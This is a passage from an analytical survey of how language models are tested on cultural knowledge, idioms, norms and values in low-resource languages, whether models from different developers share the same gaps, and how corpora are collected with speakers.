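Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, compared several skills of 22 models on the same material. They built Kinayat, a set of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a book published in 1949. One idiom, "a bean does not get wet in his mouth", describes someone who can't keep a secret: he spits the bean out before his saliva reaches it. They tested the models on these idioms, 198 Arabic proverbs from 20 varieties and 394 English proverbs.

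The simplest task was to choose the right explanation from two. With two options, a model that knows a proportion k of the sayings and guesses the rest will have an expected score of

s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1

An average of 76.3% on the Egyptian idioms therefore corresponds to knowing about 53% of them.

| Set | Average of 22 models (%) | Share known, corrected for guessing (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
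|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proverbs | 90.9 | 82 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| Arabic proverbs | 86.6 | 73 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Egyptian idioms | 76.3 | 53 | 96.6 | 94.2 |

The average score falls by 4.29 points from English to Arabic proverbs and by another 10.28 points from Arabic proverbs to Egyptian idioms. Attia and colleagues treat this as a hierarchy of difficulty, but the average includes many small models, and the strongest models don't follow the hierarchy. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on Egyptian idioms than on English proverbs. The three sets also come from different sources, so the quality of the wrong options may explain some of the differences.

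Models did much worse when they had to produce the words themselves. On average, they supplied the correct missing last word for 75% of proverbs in English and 11% in Arabic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at this task, scored 36% in Arabic. It had picked the right explanation for 94% of the Egyptian idioms, but when it explained them in its own words, it averaged 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another model graded these answers by comparing them with the book's explanations. People who rechecked 220 grades were slightly stricter on average, so harsh grading doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

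The team tested whether models could use idioms by giving them a sentence and two idioms and asking which idiom belonged in it. Models averaged 64% on this task across 150 idioms, compared with 79% when choosing an idiom's explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at choosing the idiom, with 85%, but it scored 95% on explanations. The drop is consistent with results from dialect tests, where models understood more than they could use.

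Choosing between two idioms is only a substitute for using one in conversation, where the speaker also has to judge whether it would sound funny, old-fashioned or rude. An option marked wrong can also fit the sentence. This may have happened with one idiom whose meaning all 22 models correctly identified, because 15 of them picked the other idiom for its sentence, more than would be expected from random guessing.

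Almeida and colleagues had the same problem with a test that matches 193 Brazilian proverbs to short stories. They drew the wrong options from the other proverbs and stories, and some of those were reasonable answers. After running four models, they rechecked every question that at least one model had missed, about 12% of the test, and changed roughly a third of those. Rechecking only missed questions can raise scores but not lower them, because a model that picked the official answer for a bad reason still gets credit. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the questions that the models got right.

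Proverb translation is harder to score automatically. When Wang and colleagues had language models translate proverbs into English, two metrics based on matching words or letters gave higher scores to translations of figurative proverbs than to those of literal ones, while a third metric, COMET, scored the literal ones higher. Because the metrics rank the two kinds in opposite order, a speaker of the language needs to read the translations to judge which kind is harder.

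The newest model tested in these studies was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Models from the second half of 2026 probably do better, judging by their high scores on exam questions in Arabic dialects. But those questions are multiple-choice, and older models were already much better at choosing an idiom's meaning than at explaining it.

### Everyday facts in 33 places

Much local knowledge isn't tied to an idiom or proverb. BLEnD, released in 2024, covers everyday topics such as food, family, work and holidays, with questions like when people in a region usually have dinner. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 pairs of a language and a place for a competition in which 62 teams submitted final entries. For each new pair, at least five native speakers answered the questions without using search engines or language models. They could give several answers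 or mark a question as irrelevant to their culture.

A model earns a point only if its short answer matches one of the speakers' answers, after software has removed differences such as accent marks and word endings. Ousidhoum and colleagues rejected scoring by similarity of meaning because an answer can be close in meaning but culturally wrong, such as "cake" instead of "croissant" in a question about breakfast. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5%, and the best team that described its system equalled this. The table shows GPT-4.1's percentage accuracy in the local language and in English on questions about the same place.

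| Place and language | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2 | 57.0 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

Using the local language raised scores only where the model had been trained on plenty of text in it, and otherwise lowered them. Almeida and colleagues report that the original BLEnD study found the same. Comparing the two columns helps show whether a gap comes from the language or from missing facts. GPT-4.1 did fairly well on questions about Ireland but lost 19 points when it had to answer in Irish, so its main problem was the language. It did badly on Morocco in both columns, so it probably lacked some of the facts as well.

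Exact matching makes this diagnosis less certain. Moroccan speakers spell the same word in several ways, and the alternatives listed by the annotators may not cover them all. English scores can also be too low, because a local dish may have several English names. The accepted answers to each question come from only five Moroccans, so a normal answer that none of them thought of would count as wrong, and even local people would score below 100%.

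Scores can differ greatly between places that share a language. In Tamil, GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% on Singapore and 38.6% on Sri Lanka, so a single figure for Tamil would mislead people in both countries.

The competition also had a multiple-choice version, with questions in English and each option drawn from a different country or region. This format is much easier to score but tests less. A model could pick the Korean breakfast from a list by associating kimchi with Korea, without knowing what Koreans normally eat for breakfast. Developers may also have trained on BLEnD since its release, so Ousidhoum and colleagues based their main results on the newly collected answers.

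### What a translated question assumes

Suppose a team translates an English quiz about weddings into Bengali and includes the question "Who usually walks the bride down the aisle?" Even a flawless translation assumes that there is an aisle and that somebody walks the bride down it. A model that answers "her father" gets the point for knowing about weddings in English-speaking countries. The question has no sensible answer in a village near Sylhet. The quiz will also omit the *gaye holud*, a ceremony before a Bengali wedding in which relatives put turmeric paste on the bride or groom, because its English authors had no reason to ask about it.

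BLEnD has a mild form of this problem. For most of the new languages, the team translated the English versions of existing questions, so a Bulgarian annotator might be asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival, an East Asian holiday. Annotators could mark such questions as irrelevant, which stopped the team from inventing an answer, but they couldn't add missing questions about Bulgaria. As a result, many questions in the extended test aren't local, even though the answers are.

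Translation can change conclusions as well as scores. Bagheri Nezhad reports that model rankings on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of a large English exam, change when only culturally sensitive questions are counted. Almeida and colleagues describe a similar effect with Sabiá, a model further pre-trained on Portuguese text, which improved more on tests written in Portuguese than on translated ones. A developer who relied on the translated tests would have underestimated how much the extra text helped.

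Exams written for local students avoid imported questions and have official answers. They exist in many languages, and INCLUDE-2.0 draws on them. But they cover only what schools and professional bodies test. An exam in Bangladesh might cover the country's constitution, but it won't cover what a groom's family brings to the house. For Brazil, Almeida and colleagues list the national university entrance exam and the bar exam, and note that such tests leave out much everyday and regional language.

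### Norms and value surveys

Norms are harder to test than facts because the right behaviour depends on the situation. In NormAd, a test from 2024, a model reads a short story about etiquette and judges whether a character behaved acceptably. The prompt also includes the country's name, a general value or the exact rule. A model that judges correctly when given the rule, but not when given only the country's name, can apply the norm but hasn't learned it. A Sylheti version might describe a nephew who refuses his uncle's request in front of guests.

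NormAd takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on customs organised by country. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise the Atlas for statements that begin "In Chinese culture", as if everyone in China shared one set of manners. Judging someone else's behaviour is also easier than behaving well, so a model that scores well may still word a refusal impolitely.

To test how well a model reflects attitudes in different countries, researchers give it survey questions that thousands of people have already answered, such as those in the World Values Survey, and compare its answers with each country's. Bagheri Nezhad's review reports that, by default, models' answers lean clearly towards dominant cultures.

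Critics doubt that these answers are stable enough to be very informative. The review describes studies in which answers changed with the language of the prompt or when the model was told to answer as someone from a certain culture. It also cites work in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions than multiple-choice questions did, because a fixed list doesn't let the model express uncertainty or give a reasonable answer that isn't listed.

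Suppose 70% of people in Bangladesh and 50% in Britain say that a couple should consult their elders before marrying, and a model agrees in 65% of runs in Bengali and 45% in English. Its rate of agreement is closer to the Bangladeshi figure in Bengali and to the British figure in English. Changing the language shifts that rate by 20 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the countries, so neither result shows which country's attitudes the model reflects.

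Surveys have the advantage of a large human sample for comparison, whereas BLEnD relies on about five people for each new pairing. People's answers depend on wording too. Survey researchers handle this by asking everyone the same question. A tester can do the same, using several wordings and languages, and report the full range of results. If the model's answers stay closer to British ones across that range, the finding has some value. Some of the shift between languages may also be informative, because a model that learned from Bengali text might be expected to reflect Bengali speakers when it answers in Bengali.

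The critics are right that a single survey score is weak evidence of what a model values, but they haven't shown that comparisons with people are useless. A careful survey can show how a model's answers compare with a population's under stated conditions. The average can still mislead. For example, if 70% of a country holds one view and a model gives that answer in every run, the model matches the most common view but leaves out the 30% who disagree.

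### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

Nearly all of these tests sort people by country. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that national groups, including those in BLEnD, hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. They also point to a test that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and to another that treats Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere. Anthropologists have long argued that cultures overlap, change and are disputed by their own members, so national borders are a poor way to separate them.

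If a test's five Bangladeshi annotators all came from Dhaka, a model that correctly described a wedding custom from Sylhet would lose a point. A developer who trained the model to score higher would then make it less accurate about Sylhet.

Bagheri Nezhad's partial reply is that such proxies are useful as "partial windows" onto a culture, provided nobody mistakes them for the whole. They are also practical, since surveys and official statistics are usually reported by country, and recruiting five people in every district of Bangladesh would take more than 300 annotators. Tests can still divide countries further where that matters most. BLEnD has separate sets for Assam, northern Nigeria, West Java and the Basque Country, and it covers Singapore in four languages. AlKhamissi and colleagues give BLEnD some credit for combining views from within and across countries.

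For Singapore, GPT-4.1 scored 85.2% in English, 80.8% in Mandarin, 76.6% in Malay and 65.2% in Tamil. A single score for the country would have hidden these gaps, which could come from the model's command of each language or from its knowledge of each community.

The criticism therefore limits what a good score can prove, because a model that does well on questions most people in a country can answer may still fail on questions about a particular district or minority. A bad score on such common questions still shows a gap, whatever the country's internal differences.

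### Choosing a test

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Screen many models for knowledge of common idioms | Choosing a meaning from options, figurative uses only | Guessing and faulty wrong options |
| Find out how well a model understands an idiom | Free explanation, graded by speakers | Slow, so usually limited to about 100 idioms |
| Check whether an assistant can use idioms | Speakers read idioms in the model's own replies | Some speakers may not want idioms at all |
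| Compare everyday knowledge between places | BLEnD short answers, in the local language and English | About five people's answers, matched exactly |
| Measure regional knowledge taught in schools | Exams written in the language | Little about home life |
| Separate knowing a norm from applying it | NormAd | Norms assigned to whole countries |
| Compare attitudes with those of a population | Value survey in several wordings and languages | Shifts can be as large as differences between countries |

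Many places have no suitable test, as the corpus audit showed for Malawi and most of the Caribbean, and none of the tests in the table would settle the question about weddings near Sylhet. A small team can write its own test, for example by asking ten people in the district, separately, 100 open questions about weddings, food and family, and keeping the questions on which at least eight agree. The other questions are worth saving as a record of real differences, but they can't have a single right answer.

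The team should put the remaining questions to the model in Standard Bengali and in English, naming the district each time, and have local people grade the answers. It should add about 20 questions that anyone in Bangladesh could answer. If the model gets those right and the local ones wrong in both languages, it lacks knowledge of the district rather than of the country or the language. The questions should stay off the public web, where a developer could unknowingly train on them.

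## Checking whether developers share the same gaps

Suppose the team near Sylhet puts its wedding questions to assistants from four developers. If one answers well, people in the district can switch to it. If all four do badly, the team can't conclude from the low scores alone that the web lacks the material and that someone has to collect it.

### Low scores, shared mistakes and shared causes

Developers can share a gap in three ways: their models may all score low on a language, fail on the same questions, or fail for the same reason. Low scores are the easiest to establish, since this only requires running every model on the same sound test under the same conditions. But a test can itself be flawed. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages on which models did consistently better in some languages than in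 others. They found translation errors in the problems, and most of the gap disappeared after they dealt with these and with details of the scoring. A mistranslated question can lower every developer's score, which can easily be mistaken for a shared gap.

To show that models fail on the same questions, a tester needs each model's individual answers. If two models each get 55 of 100 Yorùbá questions wrong, they could share as few as 10 of those failures or as many as 55 and still have the same scores. If the failures were independent, both models would miss about 30 questions (0.55 × 0.55 × 100). A larger overlap may only mean that some questions are hard for any model. The same wrong answer from both models is stronger evidence of a shared gap, especially if they wrote it instead of picking it from a list.

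A shared cause is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence about training. A team could search each developer's training data for a missing fact, or add text to one model's training data and see whether the gap closes. Outsiders can rarely do either with a commercial model, so most claims about causes are inferred from the models' output.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used the models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

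| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

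The random baseline is too easy to beat, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. A good exam includes a common mistake among the options, and two students who had never met might both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Errors in the answer key also make models appear to share more mistakes, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. The questions were also in English, so the results are only indirect evidence about low-resource languages.

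A study of writing systems is more relevant to neglected communities. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether Adlam, a West African script, runs from right to left. The models answered 74.5% to 81.5% of the questions correctly. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, compared with about five if their errors were independent.

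Seventy-five of the 172 shared errors concerned whether a script was used for religion, which historians could reasonably dispute. The other 97 are still far more than chance would produce if all questions were equally hard. Fukui attributes the shared errors to the text all the models learn from. But the models differed considerably in which scripts they knew well, with accuracy per script correlating at only 0.37 to 0.58 between pairs of models. Unusually hard questions could also explain part of the overlap.

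Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, gave 14 models tasks in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. For tasks with a single right answer, they counted how many models got each item right, a method that a small team could copy. An item is "very hard" if at most two models got it right. If all 14 models guessed among four options, about 28% of items would be "very hard" by chance, so a small team would still have to compare the models' wrong answers.

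Romanou and colleagues found a set of regional exam questions on which 23 models together did no better than guessing. This is probably the strongest evidence of shared failures for languages with little text, because it concerns individual questions and accounts for chance.

### Low scores in Yorùbá and elsewhere

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, used AI agents and human language experts to look for patterns in a large archive of test results. For low-resource languages, they analysed 52,584 results from seven models, six languages and four tasks. They sorted the weak results, each for one model on one task in one language, into three groups:

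- About 35% were weaknesses that all the models shared. On the Yorùbá version of a general-knowledge exam, for example, every tier of model scored 43–45%.
- About 40% depended on the task. In one case, accuracy was 58% on exam questions but 87% on reading comprehension.
- About 25% were particular to one model. Llama 3.1 8B got stuck repeating itself in 14% of its replies to prompts in this group, compared with 0.16% for GPT-5-chat.

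Liu and colleagues recommend more training text for the shared weaknesses. That is reasonable for Yorùbá, but similar scores don't show that the models lack the same knowledge. With four options per question, a model that knows about a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 44%, so two models with that score could each know a different quarter of the answers.

The same archive gives good reasons to compare models before giving up on a language. Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems overall (79.6% to 68.2%) but lower in Swahili (42.4% to 55.2%). In 12% of 301 combinations of language and task, the model with the best overall score was not the best choice.

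Models with nearly equal scores can also fail in different ways. On Chinese prompts about conflicts between cultures, Qwen3-235B scored 94.3% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.3%. Llama's mistakes mostly came from accepting a stereotype in the question, while about a third of Qwen's came from rejecting both answers offered. The published percentages are consistent with 11 of 14 mistakes for Llama and 6 of 17 for Qwen, so the comparison is based on very few answers.

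### Google's study of cultural priorities

*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compares what people value in their own culture with what models write about it. The Google team used open-ended survey answers from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. A model labelled the answers using 11 facets, such as cuisine, events and social customs, and each country's profile shows every facet's share of the labels. On average, architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of the labels, and customs made up 14%.

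The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe each country. It collected 425 responses per model per country and recorded which facets the responses mentioned. It subtracted the human profile from each model's, which gave 99 errors per model, one for each facet in each country.

The correlation in these errors between any two models was 0.968 to 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias from similar web text, and that switching models would do almost nothing to correct it.

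The correlations don't support so strong a conclusion. The following calculations are the present author's own analysis and don't appear in the study. Every error subtracts the same human figure, so two models' errors can match closely even if the models have little in common. An invented example with three facets illustrates this:

| | Architecture | Customs | Cuisine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
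| Model A | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Model B | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Error of model A | −0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Error of model B | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The two models' errors correlate at 0.998, but their profiles correlate at −0.5. Architecture has the most weight in model A's profile and the least in model B's. The errors look alike because people named architecture very often, while both models spread weight almost evenly.

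The same thing could have happened in the real data. If two models' profiles vary around an even split, independently of each other and of the human profile, their errors will correlate at about

r = H / (H + M)

where H is the variance of the human shares and M is the variance of each model's shares. The published human shares have a standard deviation of about 12.6 percentage points, so H is about 159. An even split among 11 facets gives each one 9.1%. If a model's shares typically vary by 2 points around that figure, M is 4 and r is about 0.975. Unrelated profiles would therefore produce the correlation that the study reports. If the shares varied by 5 points, unrelated profiles would produce only about 0.86, and a correlation of 0.97 would be evidence of real similarity.

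The models' profiles were probably close to even. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues describe the output as balanced and encyclopaedic, and their method makes this result more likely. A model's response could run to several paragraphs and touch on most facets, and each facet counted once however briefly it appeared. People often answered in a few words, and labellers were instructed to choose the single best category for each answer, although some of the published examples have several.

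The models may still be similar to some extent, since none of this shows that they differ. Within single facets, their errors correlated at 0.82 on average across countries. The shared baseline also inflates that figure, but by less for facets on which countries hardly differ, such as sport, which made up 0–2.4% of labels everywhere. Yet the study reports clear divergence between the models only on events (0.35). A direct test would subtract each facet's average across countries and then correlate the models' profiles with each other.

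Even a sound result would have limited relevance here, because none of the nine countries provides a direct test of a low-resource language. The three models are also old as of late 2026.

A similar problem affects a broader claim about AI writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original paper used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. When two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs still passed the original paper's similarity threshold. Pairs in general passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains under a fairer comparison.

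### Indian models that lean American

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether regional developers offer an alternative to American ones by comparing six models built for Indian languages with six general-purpose models. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o, and the other 11 models in the comparison had between 7 and 24 billion parameters.

They first compared the models' values with those of people in India and the United States. They used each model's answers to ten World Values Survey questions to place it on a map with two dimensions, traditional to secular values and survival to self-expression. With ordinary English prompts, all six Indian models were farther from India on this map than the United States was.

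Another test used 94 opinion-poll questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards American answers, and the other three leaned neither way. For example, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans said that military rule would be a good way to govern their country. The Indian model Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, far from the Indian answers and well above the 63% of Americans who chose it. Asking in Hindi or telling the model to answer as an average Indian made little difference.

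The team tested knowledge of customs with 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States. Four of the Indian models had started as general models, so the researchers could compare each with a version of its parent tuned to follow instructions. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the Indian training.

| General model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
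|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B → AryaBhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only AryaBhatta improved on questions about India. Sarvam-M did much worse than its parent, Mistral, at judging etiquette when the question named only the country. Its accuracy on Indian scenarios was 35%, barely above guessing, compared with 61% for Mistral.

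The smaller changes, for AryaBhatta and Sarvam-M, mean little because each amounts to about one question out of 46, which is worth 2.2 points. The paper marks them as statistically significant, apparently because 120 repeated runs of each question are treated as separate evidence in its tests. The 26-point drop on etiquette is harder to dismiss, although it comes from 29 scenarios. It may partly reflect poorer instruction-following, because the parent models' developers had separately tuned the versions used for comparison. The Indian and American questions also differ, so some of the gap between the two columns could come from a difference in difficulty.

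Agarwal and colleagues then studied how the suggestions affect people's writing. They recruited 115 Indian participants online, each of whom wrote about a favourite food, festival and public figure and drafted an email asking a boss for leave. Twenty-four wrote without AI, 36 with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, 29 with suggestions from Sarvam-M, and 26 with suggestions from a version of Sarvam-M given the information that the user was Indian.

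For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue, which is how many Americans celebrate their own Independence Day. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all the first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions remained generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

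The finished essays differed less than the suggestions. Their average similarity to essays written without AI was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the version that was told the user was Indian. Essays written with Sarvam-M, the Indian model, therefore stayed closer to what Indians write unaided, but the effect was small (0.28 standard deviations). The similarity score comes from text embeddings, which reflect subject as well as style, so an essay about pizza would score low even if its wording sounded entirely Indian.

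The study is good evidence that an Indian developer and Indian-language training don't guarantee Indian cultural knowledge. It is weaker evidence that independent developers end up with the same gaps, because at least four of the six Indian models were built on models pre-trained by Meta, Google or Mistral. Krutrim-2 is a better test, since Agarwal and colleagues think an Indian company pre-trained it from scratch, and it also leaned towards American opinions.

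### Differences between Chinese and American models

China offers a fairer comparison because several developers there pre-train their own large models. The results on values conflict. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two value surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese reduced the difference only slightly.

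*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found more variety. Five of its eight models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both American, were strongly aligned with Iran. DeepSeek's models were the furthest from China. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen closely matched Chinese values and DeepSeek diverged from them, though the two together reflected them fairly well. A developer's country evidently predicts a single model's survey answers poorly, and those answers also change with the wording of the questions.

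Differences in knowledge are clearer. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chinese models generally beat American ones on questions about Chinese culture. Local developers can therefore do better on local topics when they have plenty of local material and a reason to use it.

That advantage doesn't seem to extend to China's smaller languages. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compared six Chinese and four Western open-weight models on up to 21 language varieties. The two groups' average performance across languages correlated at 0.93, and the Chinese models did better only in Mandarin. The Chinese models handled French and German well but sometimes could not identify Kazakh or Uyghur, which millions of people in China speak.

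A correlation of 0.93 shows that both groups of models do poorly in the same languages, which would happen if all models simply did better in languages with more text. The two groups may still make different mistakes. They also overlap, because one of the six Chinese models was DeepSeek's reworked version of Meta's Llama. All ten models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may differ more.

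Newer and larger models do differ in minority languages, and in Mongolian the gap between two developers' models is large. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.6 out of 100 on basic language tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.5. On specialist and cultural knowledge, they scored 48.2 and 32.2. Gemini drafted many of the knowledge questions, which may have raised its score on them, but that can't easily explain its lead on the basic tasks.

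Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, asked models whether people in a given country would recognise a statement as a stereotype. With English prompts about the United States, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-5.2 all correctly identified only 13–21% of the statements that Americans would not recognise as stereotypes. The three open-weight models, from North America, Europe and Asia, differed notably in overall performance. Because the study included only one open-weight model per region, it can't separate the effect of region from that of company.

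### Why developers might share gaps

The most natural explanation for models missing the same facts is shared web text. According to technical reports that Wang and colleagues collected, 80% of the pre-training data for the Chinese model Yi came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as did most of InternLM's web text. But developers can still have different gaps, because each filters the crawl differently and adds other material. For example, Spliethöver and colleagues note that DeepSeek removed text reflecting specifically American views when training DeepSeek-V2, which then did worse on tests of alignment with the United States.

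Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The instruction sets that Spliethöver and colleagues used for further training include English conversations generated with OpenAI's models, Dutch versions made with GPT-4 and Chinese answers from ChatGPT. A model trained on such data can pick up another model's mistakes along with its style. Agarwal and colleagues found a related practice in India, where the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction sets. These studies document the practice but don't measure how much of any cultural gap it causes.

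Shared benchmarks could explain why developers neglect the same languages. A Chinese company gains international attention from a high score on an English exam and very little from improving its model's Uyghur. Wang and colleagues think this pressure and shared training resources fit their results, though they didn't test this explanation. Benchmarks explain less convincingly why two models give the same wrong answer about a custom, unless both trained on the same faulty material.

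Similar post-training probably explains some of the resemblance in style. If raters reward complete, well-organised answers, models from different companies will learn to describe a country with a paragraph each on food, festivals and monuments. That would produce the even profiles in Google's study even if the models had no shared gap in knowledge. But Qwen and Llama make different mistakes on Chinese prompts, which suggests that post-training doesn't make all models behave alike.

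These explanations can be true together, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Comparing base models from several developers would help. If the models all lack information about the same custom, the cause is more likely to be missing pre-training text. If the base models can complete a passage about the custom but the finished assistants don't mention it, post-training is the more likely cause. This comparison is possible only for developers who release their base models.

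### What shared gaps mean for speakers

Changing provider can be a cheap remedy, so it is worth trying before collecting new text. It might have helped a Swahili speaker solve maths problems or a Mongolian speaker do basic tasks. It would have helped little with Yorùbá exam questions, and the writing study suggests that an Indian writer would have gained only slightly by moving from GPT-4o to Sarvam-M.

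For some scripts, tokenizers from different developers share the same gap. Fukui tested the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Mistral, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4 on Adlam, a script invented in the 1980s to write Fulani. All four broke its letters into raw bytes, and on average they needed about 21 times as many tokens per character as for English. For Limbu, a script of the eastern Himalayas, they needed nearly 32 times as many. People who write in these scripts therefore can't avoid the extra tokens by switching among these models.

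Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes more general harm. People who ask for an email in Tamil may get a muddled draft in English, and some may decide the tools aren't worth the trouble. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which several models misjudged the feeling behind Swahili phrases despite translating the words correctly. A service that used one of those models to sort complaints could overlook an angry one, and another model might miss it too.

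The evidence for repeated errors in health care, law and public services is less direct. The closest example is a simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 language models rated English-language CVs for real job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the employers used various language models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the 20% counts as harm. Still, the result shows how every employer can reject the same person even when they use different models.

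The same thing could happen when a clinic uses one model to translate advice into Sylheti and another to check it. Suppose each model gets 10% of the dialect phrases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 1% of the phrases. If they got the same phrases wrong in the same way, the check would miss all 10%, and the staff would trust the translation more because it had passed the check. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when one model graded another's exam answers, because a grader that shares a mistake marks it as correct. So a second model is no substitute for a Sylheti speaker, at least until someone has compared the two models' mistakes on Sylheti text.

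## Collecting text and speech with speakers

If the team near Sylhet finds nothing about the wedding custom in the raw crawl and gets poor answers from every developer's model, it has to ask speakers. Early mistakes are the hardest to fix, because nobody can add a missing dialect to recordings that already exist.

### Deciding the use and the source

The intended use determines what material a team needs and how much. A few hundred items are enough for a test, provided several local people agree on the answers. A language identifier needs short samples in the spelling people really use, and speech recognition needs audio with accurate transcripts. Continued pre-training, in which an existing model trains further on new text, needs as much running text as the team can get.

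| Source | Main attraction | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Large amounts at little cost | Copies, bot-written pages, mostly the standard variety |
| Translation by speakers | Every sentence has a matching original | The subjects come from somewhere else |
| Paragraphs by speakers | Local subjects in a chosen dialect | Leaves out people who seldom write |
| Recorded speech | Includes people who don't write | Transcription is slow and expensive |
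| Digitised books | Long, carefully edited text | Scanning errors, copyright, little dialect |
| Broadcasts | Many hours of talk | Few voices, often in the dialect of the media |

Books and broadcasts are worth checking before anyone plans new recordings. Massey University's *AI speaks English* describes how the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga and colleagues use optical character recognition to turn undigitised print into text. Radio has more natural speech but fewer speakers. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), the paper on a large African speech collection led by Google, mentions an earlier corpus from radio archives with about 10,000 short recordings of only 49 speakers. A publisher or broadcaster usually holds the rights, so the speakers' consent isn't enough.

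### Scraping, translating and writing in Indonesia

*NusaWrites* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023) is the best early comparison of methods. It compares scraped Wikipedia text, translations and original paragraphs in Javanese, Sundanese, Minangkabau, Madurese and Buginese. Speakers translated Indonesian tweets and hotel reviews into their own language, and wrote paragraphs of at least 100 words on set topics such as folk tales, recipes and embarrassing moments. Buginese had no translations because the team found only one eligible person willing to take part.

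Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude that paragraphs have the most varied vocabulary and the most cultural content, but their vocabulary results are mixed. Vocabulary was slightly more varied in translations for Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese, and in Wikipedia for Minangkabau. Paragraphs clearly had the most varied vocabulary only in Buginese, where Wikipedia consists largely of repeated templates.

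The team also trained very small language models on each collection and tested how well they predicted a separate set of posts and reviews translated from Indonesian. The models trained on paragraphs or translations did better than those trained on Wikipedia. With equal amounts of text, the models trained on translations did slightly better than those trained on paragraphs, but they had an advantage because the test sentences were also translations.

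The evidence on culture is a count of English loan words. They made up about 0.1% of the paragraphs, 1% of the translations and 5–15% of Wikipedia in Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese. The subject of the source texts probably explains much of the tenfold difference between paragraphs and translations, because the most common loan words in the translations were "ac", "wifi", "hotel", "tv" and "airy" (a hotel chain), which came from the hotel reviews. The 0.1% is also too low for Buginese, where the listed loan words add up to about 2.6% of the paragraphs.

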